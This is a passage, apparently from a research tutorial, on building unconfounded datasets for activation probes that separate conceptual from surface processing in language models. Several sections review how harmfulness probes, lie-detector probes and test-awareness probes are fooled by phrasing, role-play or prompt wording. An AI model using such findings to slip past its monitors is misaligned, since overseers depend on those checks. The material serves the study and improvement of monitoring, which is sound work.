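Matching can remove the difference between the classes. Suppose the labelled items fall into two bins by the average overlap of their paraphrases:

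| Average overlap | Conceptual | Surface | Kept from each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| 0.5 or above | 300 | 50 | 50 |

Before matching, someone who knew only each item's overlap bin could guess 450 of the 600 labels correctly, or 75%. Keeping equal numbers from each class within each bin reduces this to 50%, but leaves only 300 items. Bins should be narrower for real data, because a difference between the classes can persist within a wide bin, as it did when Nabi matched questions by length. The researcher should also match the overlap of the distractors, then check that a classifier given only the overlap scores and text length does no better than chance.

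### Checking that a paraphrase keeps the meaning

If a supposed paraphrase changes the meaning, a model that follows the meaning gives a different answer and appears to have failed. Rizwan and colleagues found such items in CounterFact, including a question about a university's location paired with a prompt about the best restaurants nearby. They excluded prompts of that type.

Faghih and colleagues used one model to write paraphrases and two others to judge them. They also required a smaller model to find that each text implied the other. Human annotators agreed with the outcome on 96.9% to 98.0% of 1,072 pairs. If 3% of paraphrases are faulty, an item with five still has a 14% chance of including at least one faulty paraphrase, but less than a 1% chance of including two or more, which is another reason not to require a perfect score.

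The smaller model may label a word swap as a paraphrase because it was trained on MNLI, where McCoy and colleagues' models learned the overlap shortcut. The two judges and the 0.8 limit reduce this risk. Scores that compare activations have a similar weakness. When Rizwan and colleagues wrote false summaries using a document's own words, BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning, gave 64% of them a score at least as high as the real summary's. Similarity scores are therefore a poor way to decide whether a high-overlap text keeps the original meaning.

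Automatic checks work better for some kinds of paraphrase than others. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had people assess 4,452 machine-written paraphrases and compared automatic filters with those judgments. The filters' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 91 for formal rewrites, 77 for synonyms and 54 for changes between active and passive voice. The filters also tested whether a paraphrase followed instructions and sounded natural, so these scores don't measure only whether meaning was preserved.

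The errors they found are easy to overlook. One paraphrase changed "an engineering candidate for a software company" to a candidate "from" one, and another changed two friends' being "interested" in a room to "fascinated". When no paraphrase passed, the procedure kept the original sentence. That is reasonable for an audit, but in a labelling study even a model that relied on surface wording would pass a paraphrase test in which the wording hadn't changed, so those items should be dropped.

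Distractors need the opposite check: a judge or a program should confirm that the correct answer has changed.

### The style of the model that wrote the text

The style of machine-written paraphrases can also reveal the label. In Dumpala and colleagues' SugarCrepe++ dataset, people wrote the anchors, the language model Mistral 7B drafted the paraphrases, and a separate procedure using language models produced the distractors. For example, the paraphrase of "People standing near a table" is "Individuals are positioned close to a table". Two experts corrected the paraphrases, which protects their meaning but may not remove the formal tone. When Chataigner and colleagues asked models for paraphrases without further instructions, most of the results were formal rewrites or synonym substitutions, according to their imperfect filters.

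Such traces are hard to remove. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier to recognise which model had written a text. Shuffling the words hardly reduced its accuracy, which stayed well above chance even after another model summarised the text. *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (2026) notes that detectors using writing style can also withstand paraphrasing, but that style and topic are hard to separate. Rewriting everything with a second model may therefore leave some of the first model's style and add some of the second's.

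A probe is most likely to succeed by recognising who wrote the text when each version gets its own label from the model's answer. If the model gets 90% of paraphrases right but only 50% of distractors, most conceptual examples will be paraphrases and most surface examples will be distractors. Training only on anchors avoids this, provided the anchors in both classes come from the same source. If the other versions are needed, the researcher can select equal numbers of paraphrases and distractors for each label.

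It also helps to have one model write all three versions, including a new wording of the anchor, with the same instructions about tone and length. Several writers can work too if each contributes equally to both classes. One text-only classifier can then be trained to predict the process label, and another to predict whether a text is an anchor, a paraphrase or a distractor. If the second succeeds, the versions still differ in style, which makes the balance between the classes more important.

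## New or meaningless tokens in place of familiar ones

A model that answers from stored associations can often still do so when a paraphrase replaces "dog" with "hound", because both words are familiar. If the text instead uses an invented word the model has never seen, such as "blick", the model has no stored facts about blicks, so a correct answer about them has to come from the structure of the text or from a definition in the prompt.

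This argument rules out only stored associations. A model can still use a shortcut such as picking the last noun, so items with invented words need paraphrases and distractors too.

### Three kinds of substitution

| Substitution | Example | Question | What a correct answer can rest on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented word, defined in the prompt | A blick is a dog and a dax is a spoon. | Can a dax bark? | the definition |
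| Invented word, left undefined | The gostak distims the doshes. | What does the gostak distim? | word order, endings and function words such as "the" |
| Real word where it makes no sense | The desk considered the sincerest airplane. | What did the desk consider? | the same structure, against what the model knows about desks |

Defined words suit process labels best because a researcher can swap the definitions and check that the answer changes. If the example included only "A blick is a dog", a model could output that blicks bark just because "dog" and "bark" often occur together. With the second definition included, that association gives the wrong answer about the dax.

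Some prompts fall between the first two rows. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* includes tasks where a model has to write a story in a version of English that replaces main verbs with invented words but keeps auxiliaries such as "will". The prompt identifies the new words but doesn't define them.

Researchers often call such text "Jabberwocky", after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, but the term doesn't always refer to the same kind of substitution. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for a corpus with no invented words, made by shuffling real words among positions with the same grammatical tag.

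### How much meaning survives

Leaving a word undefined removes less meaning than one might expect. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most content words in ordinary passages with random pronounceable strings and asked models to translate the result into English. They kept the word order, function words, numbers, and endings such as "-ing".

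One passage came from a sports article published on the day of the test, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could not have seen it in training. It translated "in which he dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs" as "in which he had 88 receptions for 884 yards", which was almost exactly right, though it named the wrong teams. In another passage, restoring the single word "Netherlands" brought the translation much closer to the original. These are chosen examples without an overall success rate, but they show that a text containing undefined words can still be meaningful.

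Even when familiar words are replaced, a model can still recall stored associations from the rest of the sentence. Two numbers in that sentence frame suggest American football to readers familiar with match reports. With Carroll's own poem, models recognised the text even after the researchers had replaced nearly all the content words with "BLANK". An item meant to exclude recall should therefore have a new sentence frame and new numbers as well as new words.

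Invented words can carry hints of meaning. Carroll's "slithy" resembles "slimy" and "lithe", and a tokenizer usually splits an unknown word into pieces that appeared many times in the model's training data. Using several invented words for each item and assigning them at random keeps any one hint from correlating with the label.

### Testing a syntactic probe on nonsense

Word meaning can confound a syntactic probe, which gave linguists a reason to test probes on nonsense before anyone wanted a process probe. A syntactic probe targets sentence structure. It predicts from a model's activations which words in a sentence depend on each other, such as an adjective on its noun. But "green" and "tree" are also related in meaning, so the probe might link them without detecting any grammar.

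Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained probes on ordinary English sentences and tested them on sentences with invented words. They took English-looking nonwords that an earlier researcher had selected from a published database and checked for plausibility, then added regular endings by rule to get 1,361 word types. In the test sentences, they replaced each word for which they had a nonword with the same detailed grammatical tag, which left the correct grammatical links unchanged.

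They tested three language models (BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa) with two kinds of probe. The perceptron probe predicts the links themselves, and the percentage it got right fell by an average of 15.4 points on the nonsense sentences. BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that used only each word's own vector and position.

The structural probe estimates how many links separate each pair of words, and its score is the correlation between those estimates and the true distances. BERT's lead over a baseline that ignored the words fell by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 that comes from linking every word to its neighbour.

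The probes evidently relied on more than grammar, since the grammar had not changed. But Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about how much syntax the models represent. They note that a fair test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but they had too few invented words to do so. A probe trained only on ordinary text may fail on nonsense because its activations are different, even if they contain the same grammatical information.

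In *The Banana-Exporting Casino Imprisoned the Neutron*, Chervenak tried to avoid this problem by using real words. "The chef baked the tastiest pizza" became "The desk considered the sincerest airplane". For each sentence, Chervenak generated ten candidates with matching grammatical tags and kept the one whose words were least likely to occur together. On 500 of these sentences, BERT's structural probe found 52.4% of the links, compared with 76.4% on the originals.

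Chervenak points out that this drop is larger than the one for invented words, where BERT went from 78.9% to 67.1%. However, those two percentages come from Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's perceptron probe and a different collection of sentences, so the comparison doesn't settle whether strange words or strange combinations lower the score more.

Accidental grammatical errors can also cause part of the damage. In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) allowed a replacement word only if it occurred elsewhere with the same kinds of grammatical links, and added rules for each language, such as changing "an" to "a" where necessary. Raters judged 73% to 87% of the resulting sentences grammatical, compared with 0% to 36% for an older method that matched only grammatical tags and word forms.

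Probes lost less accuracy with this more careful substitution. They were scored on the percentage of words for which they found both the right link and its type. Across five languages, this score fell by 3.1 to 8.3 points for the multilingual model mBERT and by 6.0 to 13.5 points for mGPT. Most of the performance remained, which supports the view that probes detect a good deal of real structure. When Arps and colleagues relaxed the rule about grammatical links, the probes did worse again.

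### A probe can detect that the text is strange

Using real words as substitutes does not keep the text familiar. In every setting that Arps and colleagues tested, the models assigned at least three quarters of the altered sentences a lower probability than the originals. All three substitutions therefore change how familiar the text is, along with whatever else they change. If only one class contains invented words, a probe can succeed by detecting unfamiliar text, as it can with PRISM's invented names.

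Activations make it easy to distinguish words from nonwords. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) built nonwords by recombining the tokens of real words while keeping each token in its usual position, so that "ing" still came at the end. They classified activations from Llama-2-7B by a majority vote of the four most similar training examples. This simple method was 89% accurate at layer 13 of 32. Its accuracy was only 61% at the second-to-last token, where the word was not yet complete, so common token sequences explain little of the result.

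Those activations came from the invented word, whereas a process probe usually uses the last token of the prompt. Attention can carry the information to that token, and the word's unfamiliarity can also change the answer. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the feature for unknown entities in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused to answer almost every question in a test about unknown people, films, cities and songs. So a model may fail an item with an invented name because it declines to answer. A rule that counts every failure as evidence of surface processing would mislabel that item.

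Making the invented words look ordinary does not solve the problem. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) used invented statements such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", whose letter pairs are about as common as those in real statements. Judged by the probabilities that models gave to their tokens, these statements were still the least familiar in the study, below false statements and statements about fictional places.

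Dies and colleagues also retrained truth probes for 21 models after moving one set of invented statements into the "true" class and leaving a second invented set in the other class. In all three subject areas, the median share of real true statements that the probe no longer classified as true was below 8%. A test set of ordinary statements would hardly have revealed that the probe had learned to classify some invented statements as true. A process probe's test set likewise needs unfamiliar items to show how the probe classifies them.

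### Truth probes on altered text

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, measured what happens to a probe as text becomes less familiar. They studied ten models from the Llama, OLMo, OLMo 2 and Gemma families, with probes that separate true statements from false ones. They altered the statements in several ways:

- They added typos or stray punctuation, in increasing amounts.
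- They changed the word order to resemble the speech of Yoda in *Star Wars*, as in "Much to learn, you still have."
- They translated the statements into French and Spanish by machine.
- They negated the statements, which reverses the correct label.

To measure unfamiliarity, they used perplexity. For a text of N tokens u₁…u_N, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln P(uᵢ | u₁…uᵢ₋₁) )

where P is the probability the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 0.2, the perplexity is 5, as if the model were choosing among five equally likely tokens each time. For one OLMo model, whose training data are public, average perplexity was higher for versions of the dataset whose six-token sequences were rarer in that data (correlation −0.69).

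Haller and colleagues tested three methods on Llama 3.1 8B: a linear probe, a small neural network, and asking the model whether a statement was correct. Each reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False dataset of simple factual statements. The researchers then plotted the scores against perplexity for the original and altered versions and fitted a line. The slope was −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.64 for asking the model. For the neural network on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, it was −1.76.

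The direction of these slopes is more informative than their size. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but with a single predictor a fully standardised slope equals the correlation and can't be below −1. The values must be on another scale, perhaps percentage points of AUROC per unit of perplexity. For True-False, the text gives −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the neural network, but the appendix reverses the two values.

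Some probes showed no clear decline. On MMLU, the neural-network slopes for the two Gemma models were 0.08 and 0.29, with standard errors at least as large. Several of Gemma's linear slopes were exactly 0.00 with an error of 0.00, which looks more like a failure to learn than robustness. Haller and colleagues recognise this danger, and left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison by size because its score started at 0.59 and had little room to fall.

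### What training on the altered text rules out

Unlike Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version and tested it on held-out statements altered in the same way. The drop therefore occurred because true and false statements were harder to separate at the layer they examined, not because a probe trained on clean text was tested on altered text.

They conclude that the models' knowledge is tied to familiar wording, but the experiment leaves other explanations open. They chose the best layer on the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. A model may need more layers to process a misspelled sentence, so the same information could appear in a later layer. A typo can also remove information, since a statement about a city is hard to judge if the city's name is unrecognisable. The probes also used the last token, which changes when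 a statement is put into Yoda's word order.

Haller and colleagues also repeated the analysis on the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly, and the probes declined about as steeply. But the model had answered those questions in their original wording, and a process label depends on whether it can still answer the altered ones. If a model works from meaning on the clean version of a question and guesses on the version with typos, the two versions need different labels. A researcher who alters the text therefore has to rerun the behavioural tests on the new version.

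Translation is an exception to the general pattern. It did not measurably raise perplexity, yet it lowered the neural network's score more than its perplexity would predict. Two sets of text can therefore have the same perplexity and still differ in ways that affect a probe.

### Putting unfamiliar text in both classes

The remedy follows from the earlier two-coordinate example. Let the first coordinate be +1 for conceptual and −1 for surface processing, and let the second be +3 for unfamiliar and −3 for familiar text. If a share q₁ of the conceptual items and a share q₀ of the surface items are unfamiliar, the difference of the class means is

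d = (2, 6(q₁ − q₀))

The table shows the score for an ordinary question, with activation (1, −3), that the model answers from its meaning. Because q₁ and q₀ add up to 1 here, a positive score means conceptual processing.

| Unfamiliar share of conceptual items | Unfamiliar share of surface items | Direction d | Score of the ordinary question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | (2, 6) | −16 |
| 60% | 40% | (2, 1.2) | −1.6 |
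| 50% | 50% | (2, 0) | 2 |

If only the conceptual class contains altered text, the probe labels every ordinary question as surface, even those the model understands well. It also labels strange text as conceptual, even when the model merely copies it. Altering only the surface class produces the opposite errors.

In the second row, the difference of means still gets the ordinary question wrong, even though the 60:40 split is close to even, because the cue is three times as large as the signal. Logistic regression handles this case better because the data now contain all four kinds of item, and it can classify them all correctly only by giving the first coordinate more than three times the weight of the second. An equal split is safer with either method.

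Unfamiliar surface items are harder to find than unfamiliar conceptual ones. Copying a string of random tokens is certain to be surface processing, but such strings are far stranger than a sentence with one invented word. It is better to put the same kind of invented word into ordinary items and label them by the model's behaviour. The word can stand for something that doesn't affect the answer, as in "Ana lent a blick to Ben", followed by a question about who has it. A model could answer by following the meaning or by always picking the last name, so the same text can supply either label.

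One invented word per item is probably enough. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) measured how closely pairs of models agree on which sentences are similar. The correlation was 0.34 when invented words replaced the content words, and about 0.48 with a single invented noun, verb or adjective. Heavier substitution seems to push the activations further from their usual pattern, which gives a probe a larger cue to use.

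### Matching perplexity and token count

One class may be less familiar to the model than the other even if both have the same number of altered items, because its words may be stranger or its sentences shorter. The researcher should therefore compute each item's perplexity with the model under study and match the two classes on perplexity in narrow bins, as with lexical overlap.

Token count needs matching too, partly because invented words usually take more tokens than the words they replace, and partly because perplexity is an average. Take a sentence of 10 tokens, each with a probability of 0.2, and replace one of them with an invented word of three tokens whose probabilities are 0.001, 0.1 and 0.1. The perplexity rises from 5 to

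exp( (9 × 1.609 + 6.908 + 2 × 2.303) / 12 ) = 8.7

In a sentence of 40 such tokens, the same substitution raises perplexity only to 5.9. If one class had longer sentences, matching on perplexity alone would select items with more or stranger invented words from that class. Matching on the number of invented words, or on the probability of the least likely token, removes most of this difference.

The type of alteration should also be balanced across classes, given what happened with translation. If half the conceptual items have invented words, so should half the surface items, and typos in one class won't compensate for invented words in the other. Software that replaces words can also change spacing or punctuation when it splits a text into words and joins it up again. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026) describes a control for this in a study that turned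 "A black dog runs under a blue sky" into "A silver table jumps under a green sea". The study also ran text through the splitting and joining steps without replacing any words. In a probe dataset, the unaltered items of both classes should go through the same steps.

Matching leaves few memorised passages in the surface class, which will contain mostly shortcuts and copying. A model recalls a famous sentence word for word because it has seen the sentence often, so low perplexity is part of what makes the item a case of recall, and an unfamiliar version would not be one. A probe trained on the matched surface class may therefore miss verbatim recall, which would need its own examples and test.

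## Counterfactual rewrites and crossed designs

Matching can only use items that already exist. If nearly all the conceptual items in a dataset contain numbers and nearly all the surface items do not, matching on numbers discards most of the data. The alternative is to write the missing items as counterfactual rewrites, which are copies of a text with one property changed and everything else kept the same. With enough rewrites, a researcher can build a crossed design, in which each label occurs with every value of the cue.

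### Changing the label or changing the cue

Some rewrites change only the parts of a text that should determine its label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to turn negative film reviews into positive ones, and vice versa, without unnecessary edits. A linear classifier based on word counts, trained on about 1,700 original reviews, scored 80.0% on other originals but 51.0% on rewrites. Trained on the originals and their rewrites together, it scored 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on rewrites. Doubling the number of original reviews instead of adding rewrites raised its score on rewrites only to 54.3%.

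The rewrites helped because they broke accidental associations without anyone having to list them in advance. In the original reviews, "horror" predicted a negative verdict and "romantic" a positive one. The editors had no reason to change either word when they reversed a review's verdict, so each word now appeared in both the positive and negative versions and no longer predicted the verdict.

Other rewrites change only what should not alter the label, such as the layout of a question or the names in it.

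Process labels complicate both kinds because an editor can make a review positive but can't make a model process a text conceptually. Every rewrite therefore needs its own behavioural test, with the five paraphrases and five distractors that the earlier rule requires.

Researchers therefore have to find pairs that differ in the label and almost nothing else, rather than write them. One way is to make many small edits to one item and look for two versions that the model processes differently, much as Huang and colleagues did by swapping two numbers in a sum. An easier way is to change a cue on purpose, retest the item and assign it to a group based on the result.

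### Filling the four cells

Suppose a dataset has 400 labelled items, and the cue is whether the text contains a number:

| | Conceptual | Surface |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a number | 190 | 10 |
| No number | 10 | 190 |

The cue agrees with the label on 380 of the 400 items, so a classifier that only detects numbers scores 95% despite getting all 20 conflict items wrong. With 100 items in each cell, the same classifier scores 50%.

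The researcher can keep 100 items from each of the two large cells and write 90 new ones for each of the small cells. For example, "Ana has 7 coins and Ben has 4. Ben gives Ana 2. Who has more?" could become "Ana has more coins than Ben. Ben gives Ana some of his. Who has more?" The answer is still Ana. If the model passes the behavioural test on the new version, it goes into the cell for conceptual items without numbers.

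Many rewrites will not end up in the cell they were meant to fill. If only 54% receive the conceptual label, as in the earlier calculation, filling 90 places would take about 167 rewrites. The large conceptual cell has only 90 items to spare, so some items that stay in the dataset would also have to be used as sources for rewrites.

Weighting the existing items costs nothing, but it makes poor use of them. To give each cell a total weight of 100, each item in a small cell needs a weight of 10 and each item in a large cell a weight of 0.526. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted items that would be about as informative:

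n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 400² / (20 × 10² + 380 × 0.526²) ≈ 76

Twenty items carry half the total weight, so a few mislabelled ones could change the probe. If the small cells are empty, neither weighting nor regressing out the cue afterwards can help.

The test set needs the same four cells, each scored separately. An overall accuracy of 75% could come from 75% in every cell, or from 100% on items where the cue and the label agree and 50% on items where they conflict.

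### A dataset of mixed signals

Linguists used this kind of design well before researchers set out to build process probes. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang et al., 2020) introduced the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), which tests whether language models generalize using grammatical or superficial rules when both fit the training data.

MSGS pairs four linguistic features with five surface features, which makes 20 tasks. The linguistic features are:

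- whether the main verb ends in "-ing"
- whether the sentence has an irregular past-tense verb
- whether it has an adjective
- whether it is built like "Sue is eager to sleep" rather than "Sue is likely to sleep"

The surface features are:

- whether the sentence starts with "the"
- whether it contains "the"
- whether "the" comes before "a"
- whether it is longer than a set number of words
- whether it is in title case

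Sentences come in sets of eight, in a 2×2×2 design. The linguistic feature is present or absent, the surface feature is present or absent, and the sentence comes from one of two groups of templates. Each set splits into four pairs:

| Templates | The two features | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | agree | main training data |
| Training | disagree | conflict items added to the training data |
| New | disagree | test of which feature the classifier learned |
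| New | agree | check that the classifier can handle the new templates |

Without the new templates, a classifier could succeed by recognising a sentence pattern from training. For tasks that depend on particular words, such as irregular verbs, Warstadt and colleagues also used different words in the two groups.

The linguistic bias score is the Matthews correlation between the classifier's predictions and the linguistic label on the test pairs:

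LBS = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the counts of correct positive and negative predictions, and FP and FN are the counts of incorrect ones. When half the test sentences are positive and the classifier labels half of them positive, the score equals 2 × accuracy − 1. The score is then 1 for a classifier that always follows the linguistic feature, −1 for one that always follows the surface feature, and 0.5 for one that follows the linguistic feature on three quarters of the sentences.

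Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned 13 versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They had trained 12 of them from scratch on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and the other was the public version, trained on about 30 billion. They replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of each fine-tuning set (10, 30 or 100 sentences in a set of 10,000) with conflict items, labelled by the linguistic feature.

| Words in original training | Conflict items needed before most classifiers followed the linguistic feature |
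|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% was not enough |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | some classifiers needed none |

Most of these differences are not explained by an inability to learn the features. On control tasks without a competing cue, even the models with little training learned most of the features, and the researchers dropped results for any feature a model could not learn. The type of cue also mattered, since the models rarely relied on sentence length but relied far more on title case than on the linguistic features.

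### From fine-tuning to frozen activations

These percentages don't carry over to probes, which are trained on fixed activations. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so a few conflict items can make the linguistic feature more prominent in its activations.

The number of conflict items a probe needs depends on how large the cue is and how the researcher fits the probe. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the process moved an activation by ±1 and the cue by ±3. If a share ε of each class consists of conflict items, the difference of means is

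d = (2, 6(1 − 2ε))

The score of a conceptual conflict item, with activation (1, −3), is then 2 − 18(1 − 2ε). This is positive only if ε is above 4/9, so the difference of means classifies conflict items correctly only when they make up more than 44% of the data. Logistic regression again needs fewer. Without a penalty on large weights, it could work with only a handful, because this example has no noise. Real activations are noisy, so the number needed in practice is probably between a handful and 44% of the data.

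The closest evidence from real activations concerns truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B with true and false statements about cities and Spanish words. They suspected that the probe detected obedience as well as truth, since a model asked to state a fact disobeys when it states a falsehood. To check, they asked for the answer to a sum in square brackets and compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square brackets. The probe's AUROC for truth was 0.105, meaning it ranked the obedient wrong answer as more truthful in about 90% of comparisons.

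The researchers then added conflict items in which following the instruction would give the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" when the right answer was yes. With the same two topics, the AUROC on the bracket test rose from 0.105 to 1.000. The bracket test uses a different kind of instruction from the one in training, so the probe had learned more than how to handle one phrase.

The improvement also appeared in a less artificial test, where AUROC rose from 0.885 to 0.975. In this test, the model received a prompt to play someone such as a flat-earther, followed by either a truthful answer or one in character.

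The three formats (plain statements, negated statements and conflict items) had equal weight, so obedience still agreed with truth on about two thirds of the training data. Logistic regression worked despite that imbalance. This is good evidence that conflict items can fix a probe without changing the model, although truth labels are more reliable than process labels.

The procedure from MSGS carries over to probes. The researcher trains the probe on data where the cue and the label mostly agree, adds conflict items in steps, and tests on conflict items from new templates. This takes little compute because the researcher records the activations once and can refit the probe in seconds. If the test score is still rising after all the available conflict items have been added to the training data, the dataset needs more of them.

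### Harmful requests and their harmless twins

Probes for harmful requests are an example of training with empty conflict cells. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last-layer activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The harmful requests came from safety benchmarks such as AdvBench, and the harmless ones from general datasets such as Alpaca. Accuracy on held-out requests from the same sources exceeded 98%. A Naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and short word sequences scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%.

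The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8.0% to 37.0% of these rewrites as harmless. When GPT-4o also paraphrased the rewrites to remove the benchmarks' characteristic phrasing, the probes correctly classified 82.7% to 100%.

The results fit into a crossed design:

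| | Phrasing of the harmful training set | Other phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | in training; over 98% correct | absent from training; 0% to 43% correct |
| Harmless | absent from training; 8% to 37% correct | in training; 83% to 100% correct after paraphrasing |

The 0% to 43% figure comes from a separate experiment, in which Wang and colleagues trained probes on one harmful benchmark and tested them on others. It affects how to interpret the recovery after paraphrasing, because a probe that calls every unfamiliar phrasing harmless would do well on harmless paraphrases. The recovery therefore confirms that the probes relied on phrasing but doesn't show that they could recognise harmless content.

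Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. They found the same failure with logistic regression and a small neural network, and probes on early, middle and late layers all transferred weakly to other benchmarks. But they trained all these probes on data with two empty cells. The training set had no harmless requests phrased like AdvBench's, so nothing in training favored content over phrasing. The failure is therefore better evidence of a flaw in the data than of a limit in the activations.

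Wang and colleagues did not retrain the probe with the rewrites, which would have tested whether the activations it used contain a usable signal of harm. They could have added half of the harmless rewrites to the training set, along with harmful requests in ordinary phrasing, and tested on the rest. If the probe had still failed, the activations would probably lack such a signal.

Their other evidence does not settle the question. In a plot of the directions along which activations vary most, the harmless rewrites lie close to the harmful originals, but a signal of harm could lie along a direction with less variation, which the plot would not show. When asked directly, the models classified at least 96.5% of the original requests correctly. This suggests they can recognise harm, but the test did not include the rewrites.

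A process dataset could easily have the same gap. If all the surface items are well-known riddles and all the conceptual items are plain questions, a probe may label every riddle as surface, including new ones that the model works out.

### Rewrites that change too much

Removing the numbers from the question about Ana's coins also removed the need for arithmetic. Wang and colleagues asked for harmless words that sounded or looked like the harmful ones, and one example in their prompt turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". A probe could detect the oddity of such a phrase instead of its harmlessness.

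Even careful rewriting leaves detectable differences in the text. A BERT classifier distinguished Kaushik and colleagues' rewritten reviews from the originals with 77.3% accuracy. This did little damage to their labels, because the originals and the rewrites each contained equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

A less obvious problem in the 400-item example is that, after crossing, 90 of the 100 items in each conflict cell are rewrites, while the other two cells contain only originals. Neither the cue nor the rewriter's style predicts the label on its own, but together they do. A classifier could label originals with a number as conceptual and rewrites with a number as surface, and do the reverse for items without numbers. It would misclassify only the 20 original conflict items, which brings its accuracy back to 95%.

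A linear probe can use this rule only if the activations have a direction for the combination, but a nonlinear probe could learn the rule easily. Putting rewrites in all four cells in equal proportions fixes this.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, offer a way to do this. They studied reward models, which score a language model's responses, and wanted to measure how much a property such as positive sentiment raises the score. A rewrite that changes the sentiment may also correct typos or alter the tone. They therefore rewrote each text twice, first to the opposite sentiment and then back. If R is the score and Re(y, w) rewrites text y to have value w of the property, the effect for a text that starts with w = 1 is

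δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

Both texts in this comparison have been through the rewriter, so any unintended changes it tends to make should appear in both. For the probe dataset, the researcher would have the rewriter remove the numbers from an item and then put numbers back, and would use the second rewrite in place of the original.

The method is unbiased if two assumptions hold: the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the change, and they add to the score independently of the property. The first assumption would fail if removing numbers always made the text vaguer and restoring them always made it more precise. Reber and colleagues did not test the method on probes, and a double rewrite needs its own behavioural test, as any other rewrite does.

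### Rewrites that change too little

A rewrite can also fail to remove a cue by replacing it with a near-synonym. *UNMASK* (2026) uses GPT-4o to remove suspicious phrases from the inputs of text classifiers. Its prompt specifies that swapping a phrase for a near-synonym does not count as removal, and the system sends failed attempts back with feedback. The rule suits probes well, because "calculate" and "compute" are different words but probably produce similar activations. Fixed lists of words to replace have a related weakness, because an incomplete list can introduce new spurious correlations (*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, 2021).

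Rewrites that all make the same kind of edit cause a different problem. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give the example of a sentence about two children eating pizza. Changing either "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three" makes a description of the scene false. If every rewrite changes the verb, the number word appears equally often with both labels, so the classifier learns to ignore the number word as it would a spurious cue.

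This happened in their experiments on whether one sentence implies another. A model trained on rewrites that only inserted words scored 79.3% on new rewrites of that kind, but 55.0% on rewrites that changed a negation. A model trained on the same amount of ordinary data scored 69.3% on the negation rewrites. Using a wider variety of edits improved transfer to another dataset, even with the same number of examples.

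The rewrites also made negation a stronger cue for contradiction, although they were meant to weaken it, because editors often created contradictions by adding words such as "not". On a test where negation was misleading, training with rewrites instead of ordinary data lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 49.6%.

Uniform edits can distort the labels for a process probe. If every distractor swaps two names, the conceptual label records only whether the model tracks who did what, and a model that ignores negation could still receive it. Distractors should therefore change names, quantities, negations and relations in similar proportions for both classes.

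### Cues that no one crossed

A crossed design protects only against the cues it includes. Von Klinski and colleagues also tested an existing probe that classifies the model's activation at its answer to the question "Did you lie?" On Gemma 4 31B, this probe had AUROCs of at least 0.990 on all three of their tests for cues. But when truthful and false answers followed the same role-play prompt, its AUROC was 0.171. Some other cue must have caused this failure, and the researchers do not know which.

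The researcher's phrasing can be such a cue. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studied probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually build these probes by placing tasks inside a prompt that presents the task as a test or one that suggests ordinary use, then taking the difference between the mean activations. Noël wrote six versions of each prompt and tested all 36 pairings with the same task text.

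Two directions had a cosine of 0.9995 when they came from the same pair of prompts but different tasks, compared with an average of 0.37 for different pairs of prompts. Changing only the ordinary-use prompt moved the correlation between probe score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82 across four Qwen2.5 models. Four models is a small sample, but the effect of each prompt largely replicated on separate halves of the test items.

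Identical task text was therefore not enough, because each class had only one prompt and so the prompt's wording matched the label exactly. A process dataset would have the same problem if it used one instruction for conceptual items and another for surface items. Noël found that varying only one of the two prompts changed the result, so both classes need several wordings.

Adding every suspected cue to the design soon becomes impractical. With k yes-or-no cues, each label needs 2^k cells:

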